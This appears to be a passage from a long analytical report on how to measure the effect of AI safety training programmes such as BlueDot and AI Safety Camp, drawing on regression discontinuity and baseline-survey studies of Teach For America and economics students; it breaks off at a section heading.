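The final form also asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the programme. The average rose from 57.5% before to 68% after. The organisers asked both questions at the end because they thought applicants might exaggerate their interest to get in. However, people who feel they have learned something may remember being less committed than they were. The summer 2022 fellows, who gave their first answer at the start, showed no such rise, but they also began higher, so the difference may have nothing to do with memory.

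Jamie Bernardi began running the courses in 2021 and co-founded BlueDot the following year, according to Johnian, his Cambridge college's magazine. In 2024 he wrote that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your course". He suggested measuring something narrower, such as how many people finish a project that builds towards a career in AI safety.

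Bernardi is right about any one participant, but an organiser who follows up with rejected applicants can still estimate the course's average effect.

### How well BlueDot's ratings predicted performance

In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) examined how well BlueDot's application ratings matched what participants later did. Reviewers had scored each application on several measures, then used those scores and some judgement to place it on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted everyone rated "weak yes" or "strong yes" and some of those rated "neutral".

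| Later outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out by their facilitator as promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Jones suspected that the best applicants were keener to learn, but that this was offset on the other measures because they were also busier and some saw no need for a project, since their jobs already involved similar work.

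Jones found a little more predictive power in another comparison, in which "neutral" applicants made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants. But the review counted anyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever they went on to do, so a share below 25% is not evidence that the ratings work. In an invented example, a course has 25 people rated "neutral", 50 rated "weak yes" and 25 rated "strong yes", and a fifth of each group does well, so the ratings predict nothing. The review's method would still count 25 + 10 + 5 = 40 strong participants, of whom only 5, or 12.5%, were rated "neutral".

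Weak ratings make admissions harder, but they help a researcher who wants to compare accepted and rejected applicants. If reviewers can barely tell who will do well, the "neutral" applicants they accepted and those they rejected probably differ less than the decisions suggest. The two groups may still differ in other ways, because reviewers went over the ratings a second time and tended to favour professionals over high-school students. The review also covers only people who got in, so it cannot show how well the ratings separated them from people rated "strong no".

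Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. Their applications had shown strong skills, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now trying seriously to get into AI safety or had succeeded. These cases, though few and hand-picked, are also direct evidence that people enter the field without the course. This kind of evidence is needed to interpret the 2022 study's figures of 20 and 85.

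### Who gets in, and what the forms ask

In 2024 BlueDot based most admission decisions on three open questions. Applicants told staff that the guideline of four sentences per answer was too short. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes how BlueDot raised it to seven, matched the questions more closely to its scoring criteria and stopped asking for the applicant's university, which had predicted little.

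BlueDot Impact's reasons for rejecting applicants show what its application questions are meant to assess. *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) reports that 54% of applicants rejected from the June 2024 alignment course had described too vague a path to having an impact, and 35% had misunderstood the course's focus. BlueDot Impact attributed 92% of rejections from its governance course a few months earlier to four mistakes, of which the most common were again vague plans and misunderstandings of the subject.

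Applicants who misunderstand the course's focus are often worried about the wrong risks. BlueDot Impact gives the invented example of a data scientist who wants to remove bias from credit models. BlueDot would probably admit this person if they had strong technical skills, but it gives priority to people focused on catastrophic risks. In later advice based on about 1,000 applications to its Technical AI Safety course, BlueDot wrote that strong applicants named specific risks they were concerned about. So reviewers do select on applicants' beliefs about risk, even if they never see a numerical estimate.

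Acceptance rates on the March 2024 course suggest the same. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of it through LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends working on AI risk, but 14% of those who came through LinkedIn adverts. Reviewers did not take the source into account, and Jones thought the LessWrong and 80,000 Hours applicants were more likely to share BlueDot's way of framing AI safety. If their catastrophe estimates were also higher, admission raised the average estimate on the course by an unknown amount.

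None of this advice mentions asking applicants how likely a catastrophe is. The closest question is in the *Course Intake Form* that one group used in 2026 for an in-person version of BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* course. The form asks applicants how familiar they are with AI safety, what they have read, and what they believe is the most "neglected, misunderstood, or concerning" aspect of advanced AI development. People can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is likely. BlueDot, for example, focuses on catastrophic risks because the harm could be huge and few people work on them, but it holds that most of them are unlikely.

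A number would also help BlueDot assess its teaching. BlueDot wants its courses to motivate people, and Jones (2024) writes in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that a common failure was participants not grasping the impact of catastrophic risks. He based this on interviews, conversations with facilitators, and participants' projects, and BlueDot planned to rewrite the second session in response. Asking the same question before and after each round would have shown whether answers changed more after the rewrite.

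BlueDot has become much more selective. It rejected 24% of applicants in 2022, and later wrote in an undated post about *AGI Strategy* that it rejects more than half. Its community numbered a little over 8,000 when it wrote the post, which therefore probably dates from not long before the end of 2026. That leaves plenty of rejected applicants to survey, but there is still no obvious cutoff, because a five-step scale is too coarse to provide one and staff decide borderline cases by judgement.

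Two changes since 2022 may have opposite effects on how useful it is to compare applicants just above and below the admission cutoff. By 2024 BlueDot had automated the evaluation of applicants against set criteria, which could give everyone a finer score if it keeps the results. It had also begun hiring facilitators to teach many groups each, which loosened the limit on places. When places run out, the cutoff depends partly on how many facilitators there are that month, which has nothing to do with the applicant. Otherwise, it depends on whom reviewers consider unsuitable, so people on either side of it are more likely to differ in ways that matter.

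Rejected applicants can also get much of the course elsewhere. The materials are free online, people can apply again, and BlueDot Impact estimated in its report on 2023 that more than 100 local groups used its curricula. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would therefore measure the effect of the discussion groups, contacts and staff help with jobs more than the effect of the arguments. A cutoff may be easier to find in the Deep Field Fellowship, an eight-week programme in San Francisco that pays for housing and flights. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* page lists it for February and March 2027.

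### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to assess its impact, and Arb published the result in January 2024. Arb began with a simple model of what makes a research field productive:

Field productivity = (number of researchers) × (effort) × (productivity of each researcher) × (how well researchers are matched to projects)

Arb argued that a short camp is unlikely to change the last three factors for long, and that all three have a ceiling, while the number of researchers can keep growing. Arb therefore set out to count the people who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

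Arb surveyed participants from every camp and received replies from 24, about 10% of them. To get around the bias in who replies, it also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which took place online and long enough ago for participants to have published since.

| Who counts as a new researcher | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
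| The same, leaving out those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Told the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming the camp was pivotal for nobody who did not reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The publications in the first two rows exclude the camp project itself and any follow-up to it. Arb thought 7.9% (8 out of 101) the most reasonable figure and concluded, with 70% confidence, that the camp turns 5–10% of participants into new researchers. That range looks narrow given chance alone, because 8 out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

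Arb used the same range to estimate the cost per new researcher. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. At the lower budget and a 10% rate, each new researcher costs $60,000 ÷ 10 = $6,000. At the higher budget and a 5% rate, the cost is $300,000 ÷ 5 = $60,000. Arb's headline figure of $12,000–30,000 comes from the other two combinations of budget and rate.

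Arb Research compared this with other ways of spending the money. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, averaged $53,000 a year for people learning to do AI safety research and about $80,000 for working researchers. From these figures, Arb tentatively judged that creating a new researcher was slightly more valuable than funding an existing one. The funder gets the research for free if governments or companies later pay the newcomer's salary. But if the same funder has to pay it, the newcomer competes with established researchers for the same money, and Arb acknowledged that more researchers do not help a field that is short of funds.

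These figures assume that the 8 people became researchers because of the camp. Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have suddenly entered the field may not have needed it. Of the 24 people who answered the survey, 8 said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If half of the 8 in the tracked group would have become researchers anyway, the cost per new researcher doubles, and the upper end of Arb's headline range rises to $60,000, more than the price of a year's training grant.

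Sam Holton, who wrote the assessment with Misha Yagudin, had expected almost every participant to be on the way into the field already, and was surprised by how many credited the camp. Arb is not entirely independent of the camp. The camp's organisers list two of Arb's founders among their alumni, and Arb names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced.

Arb's filter removes people with research experience, which is a fair way to guess who could have entered the field without help, but it doesn't measure who wanted to. A physics student who joined the camp already convinced that AI would probably kill everyone would count as a new researcher, although they may have decided to work on AI safety long before. The filter would remove a machine learning PhD student who thought the risk was silly and changed their mind at the camp. Asking applicants to estimate the chance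 of an AI catastrophe would have distinguished these two students, and Arb could have checked whether the 8 had arrived more worried than the other 93.

It would also have shown how the camp's teams differ. Applicants see a description of each project before they apply, so they sort themselves by outlook before any lead picks a team. The leads' outlooks vary widely. Around the time of Arb's assessment, the camp had two streams because its organisers disagreed about AI risk. Remmelt Ellen believed that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe and accepted only projects aimed at stopping AI progress. Linda Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible and accepted any project whose lead had thought about AI risk and had a reasonable plan.

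Participants in Ellen's stream probably arrived with higher catastrophe estimates than those in Linsefors's, so a survey at the end would find them more worried even if the camp had changed no one's mind. With baseline answers, a researcher could compare how much each stream's estimates changed. Estimating the camp's own effect would be harder, because the roughly 130 people in its ninth edition were spread over many teams, each with its own cutoff.

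Some people attend several of these programmes. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page, alumni have gone on to MATS and ERA, and staff introduce promising participants to people who run fellowships. The camp's organisers report that some of their participants come from BlueDot's courses and that some later attend MATS. Three organisations could therefore count the same researcher as a success, so adding their totals could overstate the number of people. The overlap also complicates surveys of beliefs. If BlueDot's course raised someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25% and that person applied to MATS a year later, a baseline survey at MATS would record 25%. Unless the survey also asked which courses the applicant had already taken, the whole figure would be attributed to selection.

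## How Teach For America and economics courses were studied

Neither BlueDot nor AI Safety Camp has published what its rejected applicants later believed. Researchers have asked about the later beliefs of people who applied to Teach For America, an American nonprofit that recruits recent graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. Like an AI safety fellowship, it attracts people who already care about a problem, in this case educational inequality, and hopes they will keep working on it throughout their careers.

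Economists have argued since the 1980s over a similar question, whether economics courses make students more selfish or attract selfish students. They had no admission cutoff to use, but some recorded how students behaved before the first lecture.

### Finding a cutoff that nobody had set

From 2007, Teach For America gave every applicant who reached the final interview a single score meant to predict how well they would teach. The score was a weighted average of interviewers' marks for qualities such as perseverance, critical thinking and commitment to the organisation's mission. Staff had no fixed pass mark. They used the scores as a guide until they had filled that year's places, and reviewed candidates near the cutoff a second time.

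Teach For America scored applicants but did not announce a pass mark, so Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, had to find the cutoff in the data. They tried every possible cutoff in steps of 0.0001 and kept the one that best predicted who received an offer. Researchers can use the same method on any large programme that records scores without announcing a pass mark. Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, later studied seven intakes, setting each year's cutoff to zero so that they could pool the data.

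| | Dobbie and Fryer | Mo and Conn |
|---|---|---|
| Intakes | 2007 | 2007 to 2013 |
| Survey dates | April 2010 to May 2011 | October 2015 to March 2016 |
| Served: invited | 2,573 | 31,376 |
| Served: responded | 1,023 (39.8%) | 10,598 (33.8%) |
| Did not serve: invited | 4,795 | 60,376 |
| Did not serve: responded | 1,277 (26.6%) | 14,340 (23.8%) |
| Jump in offers at the cutoff | 42 points | 28.7 points |
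| Jump in service at the cutoff | 36 points | 24.9 points |

Both pairs of researchers counted responses separately for people who served and people who didn't, rather than for each side of the cutoff, and included people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The jumps are well short of 100 points because of the second look and because almost a fifth of those offered a place declined. Both studies therefore used fuzzy regression discontinuity, which estimates the effect of serving on people whose participation depended on the decision.

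### What the 2007 teachers believed

Dobbie and Fryer surveyed the 2007 intake one to two years after its members had finished teaching. Most belief questions used a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and they calculated the share of respondents who gave the most hopeful answer.

| Belief | Served | Did not serve | Raw gap | Estimate at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
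| The achievement gap is solvable | 59.9% | 40.9% | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Teachers matter most to students' success | 73.8% | 38.2% | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| Poor children can compete with richer ones | 80.3% | 54.6% | 25.7 | 44.6 |
| Teachers can ensure that most students achieve | 80.2% | 53.4% | 26.8 | 65.0 |

They combined their questions on faith in education into one index and estimated that serving raised it by 1.3 standard deviations. Serving also reduced anti-Black bias by 0.8 standard deviations on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair Black and white faces with good and bad words. General political views did not measurably change.

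These effects are suspiciously large, though their direction is more believable. Among respondents below the cutoff, 53% already gave the hopeful answer to the last question, and adding 65 points would take the figure to 118%. The estimate is possible only if the people whose participation depended on the decision were unusually pessimistic, with no more than 35% of them giving that answer without teaching. Chance is a more likely explanation, because comparatively few of the 2,300 respondents scored near the cutoff, and dividing the jump in beliefs by the 36-point jump in service nearly triples any error.

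To see whether the effects lasted, Dobbie and Fryer also surveyed applicants from 2003 to 2006. In those years, Teach For America admitted anyone who met one of six combinations of minimum marks, so they compared people who met a combination with people who had similar marks but did not. These earlier teachers showed similar changes up to five years after they had finished. Fewer people in this group replied, and the method assumes that meeting a combination does not in itself predict later beliefs.

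Dobbie and Fryer point out that former teachers may want to reflect well on the programme, while rejected applicants may want to justify not having taken part. A fellowship would face the same problem of unequal demand effects. The problem affects what people say more than what they do, so it is less of a concern for the finding that serving in Teach For America raised the chance of working in education by about 43 percentage points. But working in a school can itself keep someone hopeful about schools, so the belief effects may partly reflect where people were working when they answered.

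### Seven intakes and 26 questions

Mo and Conn studied whether teaching in poor areas leads well-off graduates to see society more as poor people do. They asked 26 questions or groups of questions and put almost all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 10 points is therefore a tenth of the scale, and doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their minds. The online appendix to *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* gives average answers by group, which lets readers compare the raw gaps with the estimates at the cutoff.

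| Measure, in points out of 100 | Raw gap between those who served and those rejected | Estimate at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the US political system | +0.5 | −10.4 |
| Blaming poverty on society, not on the poor | +2.7 | +9.3 |
| Racial resentment | −6.3 | −12.6 |
| Poor students have the same opportunities as rich ones | −4.2 | −11.3 |
| Poor families value education less | −10.5 | −8.5 |
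| Systemic injustice contributes to unequal education | +7.9 | +7.4 |

The fall in racial resentment is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is a big change for an attitude that people form early in life. In regions where most pupils were Black, serving made people 19 percentage points more likely to say they felt particularly close to Black people, compared with 1 point elsewhere. Serving did not change how close they felt to the elderly, which Mo and Conn included as a check because teaching should not affect it.

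Subtracting the programme effect from the raw gap should leave the difference due to selection, which existed before the programme. For racial resentment, this gives −6.3 − (−12.6) = +6.3, so future teachers would have been more resentful than the rejected finalists before they started, although interviewers gave marks for respect towards others. By the same calculation, future teachers would have started almost 11 points more satisfied with the political system.

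One possible explanation is that the programme changed marginal teachers much more than its strongest candidates. Another is that the estimates are too large. Rejected finalists averaged only 11.2 points on whether poor students have the same opportunities as rich ones, so a fall of 11.3 would take them below the bottom of the scale. When Mo and Conn doubled the width of the band around the cutoff, that estimate shrank to −6.4 and the one for the political system to −5.0. The estimates in the last two rows of the table hardly depend on the width of the band and agree with the raw gaps, so they look the most reliable.

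But Mo and Conn found differences of similar size on these two measures among people who had barely started. To check that the groups had not differed from the beginning, they looked at teachers from the 2015 intake who answered between October and December, after summer training but with less than three months in the classroom. On the other 24 measures, the difference was closer to zero or in the opposite direction. Mo and Conn concluded that teaching itself changes people's views more than the organisation's training does, and that a few views change quickly. An equally good explanation for the two early differences is that narrowly admitted applicants already held those views when they applied. Mo and Conn also acknowledge that the group was too small to rule out early differences on the other measures.

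### Checks for manipulation and unequal response

Interviewers scored applicants months before Teach For America knew how many places it would have, so they could not have raised a favourite's score to just above the cutoff. Consistent with this, neither Dobbie and Fryer (p = 0.55) nor Mo and Conn (p = 0.27) found unusual bunching of scores on one side of the cutoff.

People who had served were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to respond, which could bias the results if respondents in one group were keener than those in the other. Dobbie and Fryer found no jump in response at the cutoff (p = 0.92). Their first emails reached 39% of former teachers and 14% of the others, so they telephoned the others, which raised that group's rate to 27%. The calls could have brought in a different kind of respondent, but the results were nearly identical after controlling for how people were reached.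 Mo and Conn used only the email addresses on the original application forms, so that out-of-date addresses would be equally common in both groups.

Mo and Conn found that the response rate was 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher just above the cutoff, depending on whether they counted unfinished surveys, with a standard error of 1 point. They treated this as no difference. But the share of people who served rose by 24.9 points at the cutoff, so if serving made someone 10 points more likely to respond, the response rate would rise by only about 2.5 points (10 × 0.249). Their result is consistent with a rise of that size as well as with none, so even with 91,752 people invited, the test could not rule out that serving affected who responded.

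Other background characteristics were mostly similar on either side of the cutoff. Mo and Conn found no significant differences there in any of 13 characteristics, including age, race, college grades and parents' education. Dobbie and Fryer found that applicants just above the cutoff had slightly lower college grades and higher marks for critical thinking than those just below it, but found no difference on most other measures.

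### No survey of beliefs before the decision

Neither study had a baseline survey. Mo and Conn write that no data exist on participants before they begin, and Dobbie and Fryer treat earlier beliefs as unobservable. The nearest substitutes are applicants' interview scores. Scores for commitment to the mission did not jump at the admission cutoff in Dobbie and Fryer's data, nor did scores for respect for others in Mo and Conn's data. But these scores record interviewers' impressions of people who wanted the job.

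The lack of a baseline matters most when few people respond, and between two thirds and three quarters of the people invited did not take part. If Teach For America had asked all finalists about poverty and race when they applied, the researchers could have compared the early answers of people who replied years later with those of people who didn't reply. Instead they could compare only things like grades and age, which are weak evidence of whether the respondents were the people most committed to Teach For America's mission.

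The comparison at the cutoff also leaves open which group changed. A 10-point gap could mean that only the teachers' views changed, or that only the rejected applicants' views changed, in the opposite direction, in their new jobs. Mo and Conn found that over a third of those who did not serve worked in education, and that restricting the comparison to people in education, law and nonprofits gave nearly the same results. This makes drift caused by other careers less likely, but it doesn't show what either group believed at the start. Mo and Conn have made their data and code public, so others can test different bands and models, but the data lack those baseline answers.

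### Does economics make students selfish?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports an experiment in which students played the game for money. Two cooperators received $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector matched with a cooperator received $3 and the cooperator nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Standard economic theory predicts that self-interested people will defect.

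Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Economics attracts more men, and men defected more, but a gap of about 17 points remained after Frank and colleagues adjusted for sex, year of study and the version of the game. It almost vanished when players could promise each other to cooperate beforehand. To find out whether the teaching was responsible, they compared younger and older students in the versions without promises:

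| Defection rate | First two years | Last two years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% | −3.7 |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% | −13.5 |

Older students were more cooperative than younger ones in other subjects, but hardly so in economics. Frank and colleagues thought this was consistent with economics training holding cooperation back. But most of the gap between economics students and others was already present in the first two years, when it was 20 points, compared with 30 in the last two. At most a third of it could have developed later. The table also compares different people at one time, and the more cooperative economics majors may have switched subject. The 20-point gap may not be due to selection alone, because students in their first two years may already have taken economics courses.

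In a second test, Frank and colleagues did follow the same students, giving questionnaires to two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class in the first week of term in September and again in December. Students estimated how likely people were to return a lost envelope containing $100, or to tell a supplier that it had billed them for nine computers after sending ten. One economics lecturer specialised in game theory and stressed the prisoner's dilemma, while the other studied economic development in Maoist China. The game theorist's students were the most likely to give less honest answers in December than in September, followed by the other economics class and then the astronomy class.

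This study had a baseline survey and a comparison group, and the two economics classes gave almost the same answers in September. But Frank and colleagues reported the share of each class whose answers became less honest, which would also be high in a class whose answers merely fluctuated more. Students who chose economics may also have been more open to its arguments, which would violate the parallel trends assumption even if all students had given the same answers at the start.

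Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that this evidence rested on what students say and how they play games. They dropped envelopes containing money in classrooms and found that economics students, if anything, returned more of them than other students did. In *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank, Gilovich and Regan conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They argued that economics teaches people to expect others to defect, and that people who expect this usually defect themselves. Their earlier questionnaire supports the second claim. Of 31 economics students, 30 said they would defect against someone they knew would defect, as did 36 of 41 other students. But 58% of the economics students would also defect against someone they knew would cooperate, compared with 34% of the others, so expectations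 cannot explain the whole difference between the groups.

### Zurich students before their first lecture

Every semester, the University of Zurich asked students on their registration renewal form whether they wanted to give 7 francs to a fund for cheap student loans and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) uses records of 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. New students made their first decision before attending any lectures, so those decisions were in effect a baseline survey of behaviour with no non-response.

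| Gave to at least one fund | Economics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First semester | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Main stage, after about two years | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral students | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The gap of about 5 points in the first semester is selection. The gap of about 14 points in the main stage can't simply be attributed to two years of economics, because the group had changed. Students had to pass an exam to reach the main stage, then chose between political economics, which Americans call economics, and business economics. Frey and Meier compared how the two groups had behaved in their first two years, when they took the same courses. In that period, 61% of the future business students had given, compared with 73% of the future political economists. The lower generosity therefore came almost entirely from business students, who had been less generous before they specialised.

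They also compared each student's decisions over time, using the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. This comparison removes fixed differences between people, and it showed no significant effect of spending more semesters in economics. In *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, Frey and Meier (2005) called the charge that economists produce selfish students "unfounded".

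Frey and Meier's conclusion that studying economics did not change students' giving is stronger than their evidence allows. Their estimate for entering the main stage of study is compatible with anything from a 28% fall to a 75% rise in the odds that an economics student gives. In the same analysis, students of other subjects became more likely to give after their first semester, while economics students did not. Frey and Meier took this lack of change as a sign that economics had no effect, but it would be an effect if economics students would have become more generous in another subject, as others did. Frank and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. It is also possible that people who choose economics are less inclined to change, whatever they study.

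A survey that first measures people on arrival counts the effects of their earlier experiences as selection. A baseline survey at MATS, for example, would count any effect of BlueDot's course this way for applicants who had taken it. Zurich students who had attended a high school with an economics focus were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give, but Frey and Meier could not tell whether such schools attract less generous pupils or make pupils less generous.

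Frey and Meier also ran an anonymous online survey, which 18% of students answered. Of these, 73% said they gave to the funds, although the true share was 68%. Either some students exaggerated or generous students were more likely to reply, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell which. There are no records to check beliefs against, so a survey of catastrophe estimates could contain an error of this size without anyone noticing.

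### A different answer in Washington

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, repeated the approach at the University of Washington, where students could donate to two campaigning groups when they registered each quarter. Bauman wrote in Stand-Up Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* that the researchers knew each of the 8,743 students' majors, when the students had taken economics classes, and whether they donated each quarter.

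Like Frey and Meier, they found that economics majors gave less because less generous students chose the subject, and that studying it did not make them less generous. But students in other majors became less likely to donate after taking economics classes. Frey and Meier had grouped students by main subject, so they could have missed an effect on students from other majors who took a course or two.

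The difference between majors and other students makes sense if majors already thought like economists before the course. Similarly, people who knew the subject well changed their views least at the Harvard talk on AI risk. If an economics course affects newcomers but not students already committed to the subject, an average over the whole class would hide the difference. Researchers can separate the two groups with data from before the course.

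It is less clear that donations measured generosity. According to the blog Offsetting Behaviour, which questioned the study, one of the two groups, WashPIRG, campaigned for consumer protection and a "fair, sustainable economy", and the other lobbied for lower tuition and more student aid. A student might stop giving after an economics class because they had come to doubt those policies. The Zurich funds, which helped individual students, are less open to this objection.

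### Combining a cutoff with an entry survey

The Teach For America researchers had a cutoff but no answers from before the decision. The cutoff gives good reason to think that serving changed some beliefs of marginal applicants, but nobody knows how far the typical teacher's views differed from other people's at the outset. The economists had no cutoff, but they did have records from before the first lecture. Because of the first-semester records, nobody disputes that future economics students in Zurich were somewhat less generous on arrival, but the cause of later changes is still in dispute.

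Subtracting a cutoff estimate from the raw gap does not show how much of the gap comes from selection, because the estimate applies only to applicants near the cutoff. The odd result for racial resentment illustrates the problem. A survey at entry measures selection directly, for the strongest candidates as well as those near the cutoff.

Zurich also had a possible cutoff that Frey and Meier did not use, the exam at the end of the first two years. Comparing students who had just passed with those who had just failed could have shown whether further economics changed how much they gave. But students who failed and left the university would no longer have received the form, so the records would not include their later decisions.

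## The 2026 audit and the proposal to follow rejected applicants

Dobbie and Fryer could study Teach For America because it had kept a score for every applicant it interviewed. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, pointed out that AI safety programmes also keep scores, and looked at whether any had used them to measure impact. She audited what 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and ERA, had published about their own results. She used an AI system to search for the claims, then checked every figure against the live web page.

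| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' opinions. Some of the most impressive figures appeared in recruitment posts and fundraising appeals. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. BlueDot wrote that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining such roles or giving the number of graduates.

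The audit covers only published material, so its zeros do not rule out unpublished studies. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. Jones had also looked up a few hand-picked applicants rejected by BlueDot in 2024.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget, had paid for an external assessment by Arb Research. Kidd thought this was a selection effect, because the camp had struggled to raise money and needed the evidence, while better-funded organisations did not. If he is right, funders have been giving large sums without asking for public evidence, which was much of Thomas-Walters's complaint.

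She was most struck by a MATS survey in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be mistaking the effect of its selection for the effect of its program. But willingness to attend unpaid shows only that someone wanted what MATS offers, and a keen applicant may still need a mentor to get started.

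### The proposed study

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity study using the applicant scores that programmes already have. A programme would look up its past admitted and near-miss applicants and compare them, without sending a survey or disturbing a current cohort. The main outcome would be whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the second would be whether they have published. Both are career outcomes that can be found on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings.

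Applicants supplied their data for an admission decision, so she advised programmes against simply reusing it for research. They should either ask past applicants for consent or document a legitimate-interests assessment, the procedure in European data protection law for justifying the use of personal data without consent. The analysis should replace names with codes and not report on any individual. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

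Most programmes are too small to use the method on their own. She put cohort sizes at 60 people for MATS, 30 for the technical course ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, although MATS now takes more than 100. She therefore wanted programmes to pool their data. Failing that, they could compare admitted applicants with near-misses, without fitting lines on either side of the cutoff.

Her claim that all 17 programmes already have a comparison group is too optimistic. She wrote that each rejects a large majority of applicants and scores them numerically, but BlueDot has used a five-step scale and AI Safety Camp's project leads pick their own teams. A programme would first have to check whether it has a usable ranking.

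The proposal also leaves open whether a placement adds anything to the field. Thomas-Walters argued that it does only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Her design addresses the first condition. Checking the second would require asking employers whom they would have hired instead. She thought junior researchers might often not meet that condition, and cited an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026.

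### Replacing careers with beliefs

Displacement is not a problem when the outcome is a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. A graduate may take a job that someone else would have gotten, but one person becoming more worried about AI does not make anyone else less worried.

Most other outcomes are harder to measure because public profiles don't show them. To learn what probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe, for example, a researcher has to ask, and some people will not answer. Programmes could write today to applicants on both sides of an old cutoff, as Mo and Conn did with Teach For America's applicants up to eight years after they applied, but they would have no baseline answers. A study with a baseline has to start with a future round of applications and takes at least as long as the follow-up period.

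Asking about beliefs also rules out blind assessment of outcomes. One critic in the discussion of the audit disliked retrospective studies because a programme could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the result. Another participant suggested publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having someone who does not know who was admitted record the outcomes. Careers can be assessed this way, since a stranger can read a LinkedIn profile with the fellowship removed, but in a survey of beliefs, respondents report their own outcomes and know whether they were admitted.

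### How much do admission scores reveal?

Thomas-Walters argued that admission scores are informative over a wide range but "close to a coin toss" within a few points of the cutoff. Regression discontinuity does not strictly require scores to be this uninformative near the cutoff, because it can handle a score that predicts the outcome well if the relationship is smooth. But her fallback, a direct comparison of admitted applicants and near-misses, does require it.

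Her main evidence came from Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an essay urging people not to give up after a rejection. An anonymous senior researcher had listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

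The average of 0.05 shows only that the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. How noisy the first impressions were depends on the spread of the ratings, which the researcher did not report beyond noting that most fell between 5 and 8. If the spread was the same both times, the 2(1 − ρ) rule given earlier for baseline and later answers applies here too. A standard deviation of 1 point would then imply a correlation of 0.06, meaning the early ratings barely predicted the later ones, while 1.5 points would imply 0.58, meaning they predicted them fairly well.

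Another weakness is that the researcher guessed the early ratings afterwards, when knowledge of how people had turned out could easily have pulled the guesses towards the later ratings and made first impressions look more accurate than they were. The early ratings were also based on single meetings, whereas admissions teams read applications and often conduct interviews or set tests.

One case in Chan's essay involves something closer to an admission cutoff. Beth Barnes thought she had probably scored below the usual cutoff on the coding test for MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp, but she attended anyway. By 2023 she was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The essay is about people who did well after setbacks, however, so her case is weak evidence of how often people do well after missing a cutoff.

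### Yale, the London School of Economics and the missing applicants

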